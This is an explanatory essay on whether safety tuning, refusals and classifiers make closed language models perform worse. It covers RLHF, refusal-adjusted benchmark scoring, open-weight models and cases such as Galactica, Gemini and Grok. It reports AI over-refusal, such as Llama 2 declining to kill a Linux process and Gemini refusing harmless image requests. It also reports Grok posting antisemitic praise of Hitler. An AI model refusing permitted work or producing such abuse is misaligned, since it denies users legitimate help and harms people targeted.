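# Open-source AI and the debate over whether safety restrictions make closed models perform worse

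## What is claimed, and what "restriction" and "performance" mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained to predict text. Developers restrict these models by training them to refuse some requests, placing filters around them, and withholding some models from the public entirely. Many companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while other developers publish theirs for anyone to download and alter. Since 2023, advocates of published models have argued that safety training and fear of bad press make the companies' models perform worse, and that small published models tuned to follow instructions can match much larger ones.

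The dispute matters for regulation as well as for customers' choices. If restrictions make models perform much worse, companies have a commercial reason to drop them and users have a reason to switch to other models. If the effect is small, one of the main objections to requiring restrictions becomes weak. But people on both sides tend to treat several different claims as one, and they use "restriction" and "performance" in more than one sense. Separating these claims and meanings takes some knowledge of how developers build a chat model.

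### How developers make a chat model

Developers first train a model only to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how such a model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave the name George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. The "405B" means that the model has 405 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, and stopped.

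Two kinds of further training account for most of that difference. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it does what the user asks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare answers and say which they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The chat model then generates answers of its own, and training makes the answers that the reward model scores highly more probable. In its usual form the quantity that training maximises is

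reward = r(x, y) − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where x is the request, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and λ sets how heavily that movement counts against it. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. If they push too hard against it, the score goes on rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Among its signs in early chat models Lambert lists stock phrases, hedging, flattery and needless refusals, and users in 2023 had a phrase for the whole syndrome: "too much RLHF".

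Safety training is the part of this tuning that teaches a model to refuse or limit harmful answers. It uses the same methods, but the example answers include refusals, and harmful answers get low ratings. The model can learn the wrong pattern from this and begin to over-refuse, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. When asked how to kill a Linux process (to stop a running program), the chat version of Llama 2 declined, saying that one should not harm processes "or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 made a similar mistake later in 2023. Lambert thinks it is wrong to blame RLHF as a method for these cases. He attributes them to the developers' choice of data and of the balance between safety and other goals, and partly to the standing instructions the models were given. He adds that such refusals have since become less prominent.

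A safety classifier, by contrast, is a separate program that screens requests or answers and can block them without changing the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a current example. Smaller AI systems check for restricted biology tasks, and when one flags a request, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological ability than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false alarms so that it could release the model sooner. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its own tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

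"Restriction" can mean a change to the model or a barrier in front of it, and only a change to the model can make the model itself less able. Fable 5 is an unusually clear example of a barrier, since Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, reports that it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the public cannot use, with extra guardrails added. The two kinds of restriction are easy to confuse from the outside. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes a classifier's block from a refusal by the model itself, but a programmer receives both labelled "refusal" and has to read another field to learn which classifier fired.

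### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed, or proprietary, model is available only through its developer's app or programming interface. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) classifies Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek's models as open-weight, and Claude and GPT as closed.

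Strictly, "open source" means more than published weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, considers weights only part of what people need to study and rebuild a model, because they come without the training code and data. Its Open Source AI Definition requires the code, the parameters and all the training data that the developer may legally share. For data that nobody may share, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition passed Pythia and OLMo, two research models, and failed Llama 2 and Mixtral, which many people call open source. The security specialist Bruce Schneier objects in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data is the source code of a neural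 network, so a definition that lets developers keep some of it secret "makes no sense". The Open Source Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its original data.

In the debate over restrictions, most people use "open source" to mean any open-weight model. That is close enough for someone who wants to escape restrictions, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and train it further. Licences put some legal limits on this. DeepSeek uses a permissive licence, while Llama comes with an acceptable-use policy, though Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many such terms. The strict sense matters more to someone who wants to know what safety training does to a model, because a researcher needs the data and code, not just the weights, to repeat the tuning without the safety examples and compare the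 two results.

### The leaked memo and the case for uncensored models

The debate took shape in the spring of 2023. In late February, Meta launched LLaMA, a set of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and the weights leaked within about a week. In early April, Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, posted a critique of the company's strategy on an internal system. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Patel and Ahmad (2023) introduced it there as the opinion of one Google employee and said they disagreed with it. The next day, Bloomberg named Sernau in *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), which reported that colleagues had shared his critique thousands of times. Google did not comment on the content.

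Sernau's argument that Google had no moat, or lasting advantage over competitors, starts with the cost of tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets people tune a model without storing a change to every parameter. It expresses the update as a product of much smaller matrices, which shrinks it by a factor of up to several thousand. Sernau wrote that such an update cost around $100 for the popular model sizes and took less than a day to train. One volunteer can add instruction tuning and another can then add dialogue, whereas a company that retrains a giant model from scratch discards earlier improvements along with the old parameters. He wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He concluded that small models would overtake large ones because more people could improve them, and do so faster.

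Sernau thought people would not pay for a restricted model once free, unrestricted ones were comparable in quality. He listed responsible release, the practice of limiting who gets a model and for what, among the problems that outsiders had dealt with. He wrote that it was less solved than "obviated", since whole websites already offered image models with no restrictions and text models would soon follow. He called the control that Google and OpenAI might believe they had over how people used language models "a fiction", because anyone with an unsanctioned purpose could pick a free model instead.

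Sernau granted Google's models a slight edge in quality and never claimed that safety training had made them less able. His conclusion requires rough equality between the free models and the paid ones, and his evidence for that was thin. It included GPT-4's ratings of Vicuna, a small tuned LLaMA, though he himself called that rating method suspect. It also included a comparison with ChatGPT in which people preferred Koala, a small model from Berkeley, or had no preference more than half the time. That figure counts every tie in Koala's favor, and people who did have a preference chose ChatGPT slightly more often. The remark about responsible release depends on the same equality. A free model without restrictions makes a company's restriction pointless for anything the free model can do, but the restriction still keeps people from using abilities that no free model has.

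Later that month Eric Hartford, a developer who had released open chat models with most of the refusals trained out, explained in *Uncensored Models* why such models should exist. He wrote that developers had tuned open models on answers from ChatGPT. When those answers included refusals, the new models learned OpenAI's choices about when to refuse and how to word it.

Hartford wanted alternatives partly because ChatGPT's answers reflected American popular culture and, in his view, progressive politics. He thought every country, faith and party should be able to have its own model. He also argued that refusals obstruct legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, erotic role-play for adults, and asking out of curiosity how something dangerous works, which is not a crime. His third argument was about ownership. He thought a program on his own computer should do what he asks,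 as his car and toaster do. His last reason, which he called composability, was technical. People who want to add values of their own choosing need an instruction-tuned model that doesn't already have someone else's. In support, Hartford cited the leaked memo, writing "Even Google knows this is inevitable", which attributes one engineer's view to the company.

He also conceded that it was clearly good for chatbots on popular public services to resist dangerous questions. He called OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good" for general purposes, but objected to having no alternative.

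Only the reason about legitimate uses concerns performance, in the sense of what a user can get from a model, since a model that refuses to write a murder scene may still be able to write one. Culture and ownership are questions of value, which test scores cannot settle. Lambert gives Hartford some support on composability. He finds that heavily tuned models can be hard to change, and he often prefers to start from a base model when he wants to steer refusals. The motives Lambert finds among supporters of open models (commercial interest, scientific progress, distrust of concentrated power, freedom) would all remain even if restrictions were shown not to reduce performance.

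### Four claims, and the opposing view

The memo, Hartford's post and the arguments that followed contain four claims about restrictions and performance:

- Safety training lowers ability: the model does worse even at tasks that have nothing to do with harm.
- Refusals and filters lower usefulness: whatever the model can do, the user gets less of it.
- Fear of bad press makes companies hold back, by withholding models or by restricting them more than the danger warrants.
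- Small tuned open models have caught up with the large closed ones.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Small open models could have caught up through better data or cheaper tuning, even if safety training did not make closed models worse. If safety training did make a closed model worse, that model could still outperform open ones if its lead was large enough. The claim about the press concerns motives, so benchmarks can't test it. Hartford listed "PR protection" among the benefits a company gets from alignment, along with political and legal protection. Anthropic says it blocks biology queries because of possible misuse, but the same block could also provide PR protection.

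Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the ability a model loses when developers tune it towards human preferences, whether for helpfulness or safety. The part caused by safety training is the safety tax. Tuning can reduce a model's ability. When OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, its scores on some public language tests fell, and the company mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training to restore them. Lambert also describes an experiment in which researchers tuned a model to navigate city streets using directions such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. Accuracy per step fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after tuning on example answers, but rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning. He also reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the amount a model forgot was closely correlated with how far it had moved from its starting point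 (R² = 0.96). They measured that distance with a KL term like the one in the RLHF formula but with the two models in reverse order, which gives a different quantity. None of these experiments isolated safety training, but they make a safety tax plausible and suggest that its size would depend on how developers do the training.

The opposing view is that tuning makes models more useful, so it is wrong to call its effect a tax. Lambert argues that a base model has a good deal of ability it cannot deliver because it only continues text, and that tuning draws this ability out. His example is OLMoE, a small open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI. For the second version, the institute changed the tuning but kept most of the original training, and the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. He finds that learning from preferences alone also improves mathematics and coding,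 and some researchers go further and argue that the alignment tax can be negative. He recalls that many papers after ChatGPT's release proposed replacing RLHF with a little instruction tuning, but later work kept finding RLHF and related methods hard to do without.

This is strong evidence against the claim that tuning as a whole makes a model worse. It is weaker evidence against the claim about safety training, because the 13-point gain from all the tuning could include a small loss from the part that teaches refusals. Both sides often cite results about tuning in general as if they were about safety training.

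### A score that counts refusals

The claim about usefulness needs a measure on which a refusal costs something. The simplest one counts each refusal as a failure:

score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on answered questions

If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that refuses 20% of questions and is 90% accurate on the rest scores 72% (0.8 × 0.9). A less able model that is 80% accurate and refuses nothing scores 80%. The more accurate model scores higher only if it refuses fewer than about 11% of the questions (1 − 0.8/0.9).

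The example assumes the refused questions are as hard as the others. Suppose the first model would get 90 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If the 20 it refuses include all 10 it would have got wrong, it loses only 10 correct answers and scores 80%, level with its rival. If it would have got every refused question right, it scores 70%. Filters target particular subjects, which may be harder or easier than the rest of the test, so real refusals are not a random sample of the questions.

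When a weaker model answers the questions that the first model refuses, the formula adds the refusal rate times the weaker model's accuracy on those questions. If that accuracy is 80%, the total in the example rises from 72% to 88%, close to 90%. The same model can therefore get two quite different scores on one test, depending on how refusals are handled. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes such a case, in which the evaluation company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

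Together, the two figures give a range for Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered. The gap of 37.62 points consists of correct answers from Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.62% of the questions. It got 55.56% right itself, so it refused at most 44.44%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%. The model was highly capable, but a user without the fallback would have received correct answers to little more than half of the questions.

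How much the restrictions lower scores depends heavily on the subject. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Anthropic says fewer than 5% of sessions are rerouted on average, while Artificial Analysis found rerouting in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. A writer can therefore make the restrictions look ruinous by citing GPQA Diamond or trivial by citing the overall index. Developers' launch figures need the same care. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* warned that the public would not necessarily get the published scores, because the filters would send some prompts to Opus 4.8.

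Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) provides later evidence on the assumption about difficulty. It reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, the model fell back on weaker models for 23 of 267 tasks, and that counting those tasks as failures lowered its score from 85.02% to 79.03%. These scores imply that the runs using weaker models succeeded on 16 of the 23 tasks, or 70%, compared with 86% of the other 244. The filtered tasks may have been harder than average, or the weaker models may have failed tasks that Fable 5.1 would have completed. Only running Fable 5.1 without its classifiers could distinguish these explanations.

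The formula also scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer, though the two can affect a user very differently. A refusal sends the user elsewhere, while a confident error may mislead them. The score makes sense only on tests whose questions are harmless, because a model should refuse when someone asks for help with a weapon.

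## Fear of bad press: what companies withheld, withdrew or loosened

Developers make chatbots refuse to help build weapons in order to prevent harm, but advocates of open models suspect that many other restrictions exist mainly to keep the company out of the news, a benefit that Hartford called "PR protection". They are conflating three motives: fear of embarrassment (damage to the company's reputation), fear of legal liability (including lawsuits, fines and bans), and fear of danger (harm to users or other people).

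OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lists among the company's aims preventing serious harm and protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" (OpenAI, 2025). That wording appears in the version of 12 February 2025 and again in the version of 27 October. Reputation clearly matters to the company, but it is harder to tell how much of any particular restriction it explains.

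A company's decisions are better evidence of its motives than its general aims are, because each motive would lead it to act differently. A company that fears danger should restrict an ability everywhere it is available, whether or not anyone has complained. One that fears embarrassment will react to publicity, and may leave the same ability available where few people will notice. Fear of liability should produce restrictions that follow the law, such as refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. This test is imperfect because harm from an AI system usually also brings its developer bad press and sometimes a lawsuit.

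### Galactica, November 2022

On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and a public demo. Meta advertised the model's ability to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write scientific code. Two days later the company took the demo down. VentureBeat (2023) attributed the withdrawal to an outcry over false output that sounded like plausible science. MIT Technology Review, quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, called the episode proof that large technology companies had a blind spot about the limits of language models.

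In a post that Stuff (2022) reproduced, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the demo was offline for now, so people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it", and asked whether they were happy. He cited no harm that Meta had discovered, and the post reads as a complaint that critics had forced the decision.

Meta also disabled the Galactica demo but, as The Conversation noted, left the code available for anyone to use. Danger was part of the public argument. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, described a controversy over false or misleading articles and raised the question of whether the model was dangerous. Closing the demo gave some protection by keeping Galactica from people without the skill to run the code. But others could still have used it to mass-produce fake papers, so Meta's behaviour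 fits embarrassment better than concern about danger.

Galactica is an awkward example for advocates of open models because it was itself an open model. Critics objected to its errors, which no restriction had caused. The bad press deprived the public of an easy way to try the model.

### Google's caution with LaMDA

OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica's demo closed. Google already had LaMDA, a conversational language model, but had no plans to rush it out to the public. At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, replied that giving people wrong information carried much more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes CNBC's report of the exchange.

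According to Gizmodo, Dean and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, were partly worried that a chatbot's mistakes would damage people's trust in the company's existing products. Billions of people used its search engine, so Google had much more to lose than a start-up did.

James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, gave a different reason that month. Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, reported him telling a Fortune conference that such technologies came with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges". Curry added that regulators might step in if companies were careless, which suggests a legal motive too. Google may have been worried about both danger and its reputation, but Dean's explanation deserves more weight. He was answering employees who thought Google was falling behind, and a manager gains little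 by telling them that the company fears embarrassment if the real reason is public safety.

BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* reports that Dean and Pichai said Google had similar capabilities to OpenAI's and was choosing not to release them. This is the best support in the record for the claim that fear of bad press made a company withhold a model, but it doesn't show that the fear made the model worse. The statement was a convenient thing to tell worried staff, and outsiders could not check it. If it was true, Google's caution delayed a product without reducing its quality. Dean expected wrong information to cause the embarrassment, so he was worried about a real weakness in the product as well as how it would look.

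### Gemini's images of people

Under competitive pressure from ChatGPT, Google released its own chatbot, first as Bard and then as Gemini. In early February 2024 it added a feature that could generate images of people. Users soon posted pictures it had made of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. The tool also often blocked requests for images of white people, and conservative commentators accused Google of bias against them, according to an NPR report in Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Google paused the generation of images of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

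*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), published the next day by Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan, described two separate faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a request didn't specify who to show, for example when someone asked for football players. The tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings, so the feature produced inaccurate images. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused some harmless requests entirely.

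Raghavan said Google had tuned the feature this way to avoid violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, all of which earlier image generators had produced, and to serve users all over the world. Fake pictures of real people can hurt those people and invite lawsuits, so preventing harm and avoiding liability are both plausible motives for that part of the tuning. Accuracy was also a reason to show a variety of people. Researchers cited by NPR pointed out that many image collections contain mostly white people, or show most doctors as men, and a model that copies them will misrepresent the world.

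NPR's reporter inferred that Google had tried to avoid a public relations crisis over gender and race and had run into another over accuracy and history. Raghavan did not give that reason for the tuning in his account. The motive for the pause is much clearer. It followed viral posts, Raghavan called the results "embarrassing and wrong", and Pichai told staff in a memo that some responses had offended users and shown bias, which he called "completely unacceptable".

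Of these cases, Gemini comes closest to showing that a restriction made a product perform worse. A user who wanted an accurate picture of an eighteenth-century American politician could get an inaccurate one because of Google's tuning. But Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from the company's underlying models, and that its image feature ran on a model called Imagen 2. Neither his account nor NPR's includes a test of whether Imagen 2 could draw an accurate picture without the app's adjustments.

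When asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Google's Gemini chatbot replied that it was difficult to say. By the time NPR reported on the affair, the chatbot was answering that Stalin was directly responsible for millions of deaths. NPR doesn't explain how Google changed the answer. The quick correction suggests that the model already contained the facts and that its first answer was evenhanded where it shouldn't have been.

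### Grok, July 2025

Removing restrictions can also bring bad press. Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its replies, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as it could substantiate them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to NPR's report, published by Michigan Public as *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI removed the instruction that day and announced that it had taken steps to ban hate speech before Grok posts.

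xAI gave a fuller explanation late on Friday, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. The company apologised and blamed outdated code, which had made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. The statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes at length, put the duration at 16 hours and described the fault as independent of the underlying language model.

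This account leaves some things unexplained. The Decoder reports that the faulty instructions included the line about political incorrectness and one against blindly following mainstream opinion or the media. But the line about political incorrectness was added over the weekend and removed on Tuesday, so it was in place for longer than 16 hours. Czopek (2025), in the PolitiFact article *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, judged that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably contributed too. xAI also had an obvious interest in saying that its model was sound, particularly as it was launching Grok 4 at about the same time.

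All three motives could explain why xAI restored its restrictions. The posts were humiliating for the company and abusive towards the people they targeted. They also brought legal trouble. Maginative mentions a complaint to the European Commission about Grok's remarks on Polish politicians, and reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdogan. xAI has not said which of these concerns mattered most.

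Grok's case is evidence that companies have good reason to fear bad press. A chatbot's answers reach a very large audience under its developer's name, and one bad day can affect the company's reputation more than months of ordinary answers. If xAI's explanation is right, the instructions around Grok made it offensive within days, and removing them required no retraining. The case would then also show how much a chatbot's behavior can change while the model stays the same.

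### The move towards answering more

By then several large developers had begun to loosen their rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published with the February version, committed the company to "intellectual freedom" and encouraged its models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, while still refusing to give detailed instructions for building a bomb. One rule in the document, "No topic is off limits", tells the model never to avoid a subject solely because it is controversial, on the grounds that silence favours the prevailing view. Heise's *Model Specs* adds that OpenAI had recently removed warnings that told users when they had raised sensitive topics.

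A company ruled by fear of embarrassment should hold back most on controversial subjects, so the change counts against the claim as a general description of OpenAI in 2025. But OpenAI may still have cared about its reputation, because fear of bad press also gives companies a reason to answer once the public mocks chatbots for being timid. A year earlier, Gemini's refusals had brought Google as much ridicule as offensive answers might have.

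OpenAI probably had different motives for the prohibitions it kept. The model must not reproduce copyrighted song lyrics or the full text of a copyrighted book, even for a developer who has told it to act as a library assistant, and legal liability is the natural explanation. The ban on erotica is harder to explain. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that hard rules, which users can't override, mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order in which the model obeys instructions. An explicit story about consenting adults fits none of these categories very well. In February 2025 OpenAI was already exploring how to permit such stories in "age-appropriate contexts", after many users had asked for a "grown-up mode". Protecting children may therefore explain part of the ban, and concern about reputation is a plausible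 explanation for the rest.

In a stranger example from the Model Spec, a user wants to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume to work out how much explosive to buy. The model should refuse. If another user asks for the volume of such a bomb but shows no sign of wanting to build it, the model should answer that it is 4/3 × π × r³, or about 4.2 cubic metres. The formula is in school textbooks, so withholding it would hardly slow down a bomber. OpenAI says the model should refuse the first user because helping would implicitly endorse the illicit plan. That reason has more to do with what the company appears to approve of than with how dangerous the answer is, though one can also defend it as a matter of principle.

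Meta loosened its policy two months later with Llama 4, an open-weight model. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the model refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. interest.co.nz also reported Meta's claims that unequal refusals, where a model answers one political side and not the other, had fallen below 1%, and that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3.

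Meta presented the change as a correction of bias. In a blog post quoted by 404 Media, it said leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics. Gizmodo saw another motive, noting that Mark Zuckerberg had been working hard to win favour with the US administration. If so, Meta was responding to political and regulatory pressure that favoured fewer refusals. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios he could not see why a company would advertise the change. He regards refusals as an important part of making a model usable for many people. The figures show that Llama 3.3, another open-weight model, had been refusing political questions too. Open release does not remove the fear of embarrassment, because a developer's name is attached to its model whether or not it publishes the weights.

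Loosening has not been uniform. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* announced additional rules for users aged 13 to 17. Some reticence may also not be deliberate. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. Fear of those countries' laws could explain this, but so could training data with little such criticism, and the board left open whether the developers intended it.

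### A looser model and its test scores

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, the most-used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) gives user feedback as the reason. The old model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded preachy. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) likewise describes growing complaints about a stiff and overbearing tone. The wish to satisfy users is an ordinary commercial motive, and it works against all three motives for restriction.

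OpenAI's example is a request for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. Both models could use the same equations, but GPT-5.2 Instant first said it could not help anyone hit a real target at long range and gave a long list of conditions before supplying the physics. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the arrow's speed and weight and began the calculation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) also compares this release with the earlier model, reporting how often each stayed within OpenAI's content rules on conversations chosen for their difficulty. On sexual content the share fell from 92.6% to 86.6%, and on self-harm from 92.3% to 89.5%. On non-violent illicit behaviour it rose from 83.2% to 92.1%, so the new model was not laxer in every category. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. For sexual content it relied partly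 on separate safeguards in ChatGPT, which replaced some of the model's own refusals.

The new model did better on some measures of ability and worse on others. It scored 54.1% on HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 realistic health conversations, compared with 55.4% for its predecessor. It was better at expressing doubt when the answer was uncertain, but worse at handling emergencies. On OpenAI's internal test of questions in fields such as medicine and law, false statements fell by 19.7% without web search and by 26.8% with it. These figures cannot show how the change in refusals affected ability, because OpenAI also changed how the model wrote and used search results.

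## Human ratings: a small instruction-tuned model preferred to one over 100 times larger

Some of the strongest early evidence that a small tuned model can beat a much larger one came from a closed company, before the open models of 2023. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, the default on its programming interface. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

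The larger model is about 135 times the size of the smaller one. People could cite the raters' preference for the smaller model as evidence that size matters little, or that making a model safer doesn't make it perform worse. Whether it supports either claim depends on how OpenAI trained the models and what it asked the raters to do.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three training steps, which OpenAI applied to GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In the first step, supervised tuning, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. The contractors had also written most of the prompts, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions at the time.

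The second step produced a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training adjusts the reward model's scores, r, to make this loss as small as possible across all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

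The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, σ(1) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the first answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater does prefer it, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater prefers the other answer, in which case training shifts the scores towards the rater's choice. Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a 2-point difference gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score would change none of these predictions, so OpenAI set the average score of the contractors' own example answers to zero.

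Raters don't always agree, which limits how well any program can predict their choices. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data, and 70% accurate for other contractors.

The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customers' prompts, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each answer it used

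reward = r(x, y) − λ × log(p_new(y | x) / p_tuned(y | x))

where p_new is the probability of answer y to prompt x under the model in training, and p_tuned is its probability under the supervised model from which training started. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the KL term in the general formula for RLHF.

OpenAI set λ at 0.02. Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the new model makes each token about 1.65 times as probable as the supervised model did. The logarithm of that ratio is about 0.5 per token, or 50 for the whole answer, so the penalty is 0.02 × 50, or 1 point. A change that large improves the total score only if it raises the reward model's score by more than 1 point. Raters gave poor marks to models trained without the penalty and to models trained with λ at 2.

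For the largest model, supervised tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3 originally. OpenAI argues that so little training has a limited capacity to teach new abilities and mostly "unlocks" ones GPT-3 already had. Lambert makes the same argument about tuning in general.

### What the raters preferred

In the main test, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. GPT-3 follows instructions better when the prompt starts with a few examples of what the user wants, so the researchers also tested it with such a prefix, after two of them had each spent an hour looking for the best one. The contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, plus or minus 4 points.

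The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT also did better than the largest GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the prefix. Ouyang and colleagues give no percentage for this result in their text, but their chart compares both models with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which the small InstructGPT beat more often than the large GPT-3 did.

About 46% of customers' prompts asked for writing such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were general-knowledge questions, and 11% asked for ideas, such as ways to regain enthusiasm for a career. Customers had entered these prompts on a web page for trying out models. They had written them for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

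The raters were a less varied group than the customers. OpenAI found them through Upwork and Scale AI, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. It selected them partly for how closely they agreed with its own researchers. They had also supplied the training data, so they might have preferred InstructGPT only because it had learned their tastes. To check this, OpenAI hired a second group, who had supplied no training data and took no screening test. The second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first.

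The second group's ratings make it unlikely that InstructGPT was preferred only because it suited the people who trained it. But neither group had written the prompts, so raters had to guess what each customer wanted. Most comparisons had only one rater. In *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, Türkoğlu (2026) cautions that the preference for the smaller model did not show that it was useful for engineering work.

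### Helpfulness, harmlessness and the absence of refusals

OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. The evaluation instructions made an exception when one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law.

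The final ratings therefore do not measure helpfulness alone. Raters following these instructions might have preferred a polite refusal to a dangerous answer, even though a score that counts every refusal as wrong would penalize that choice. In principle, raters could have preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 because it was less harmful, even if it was no more useful.

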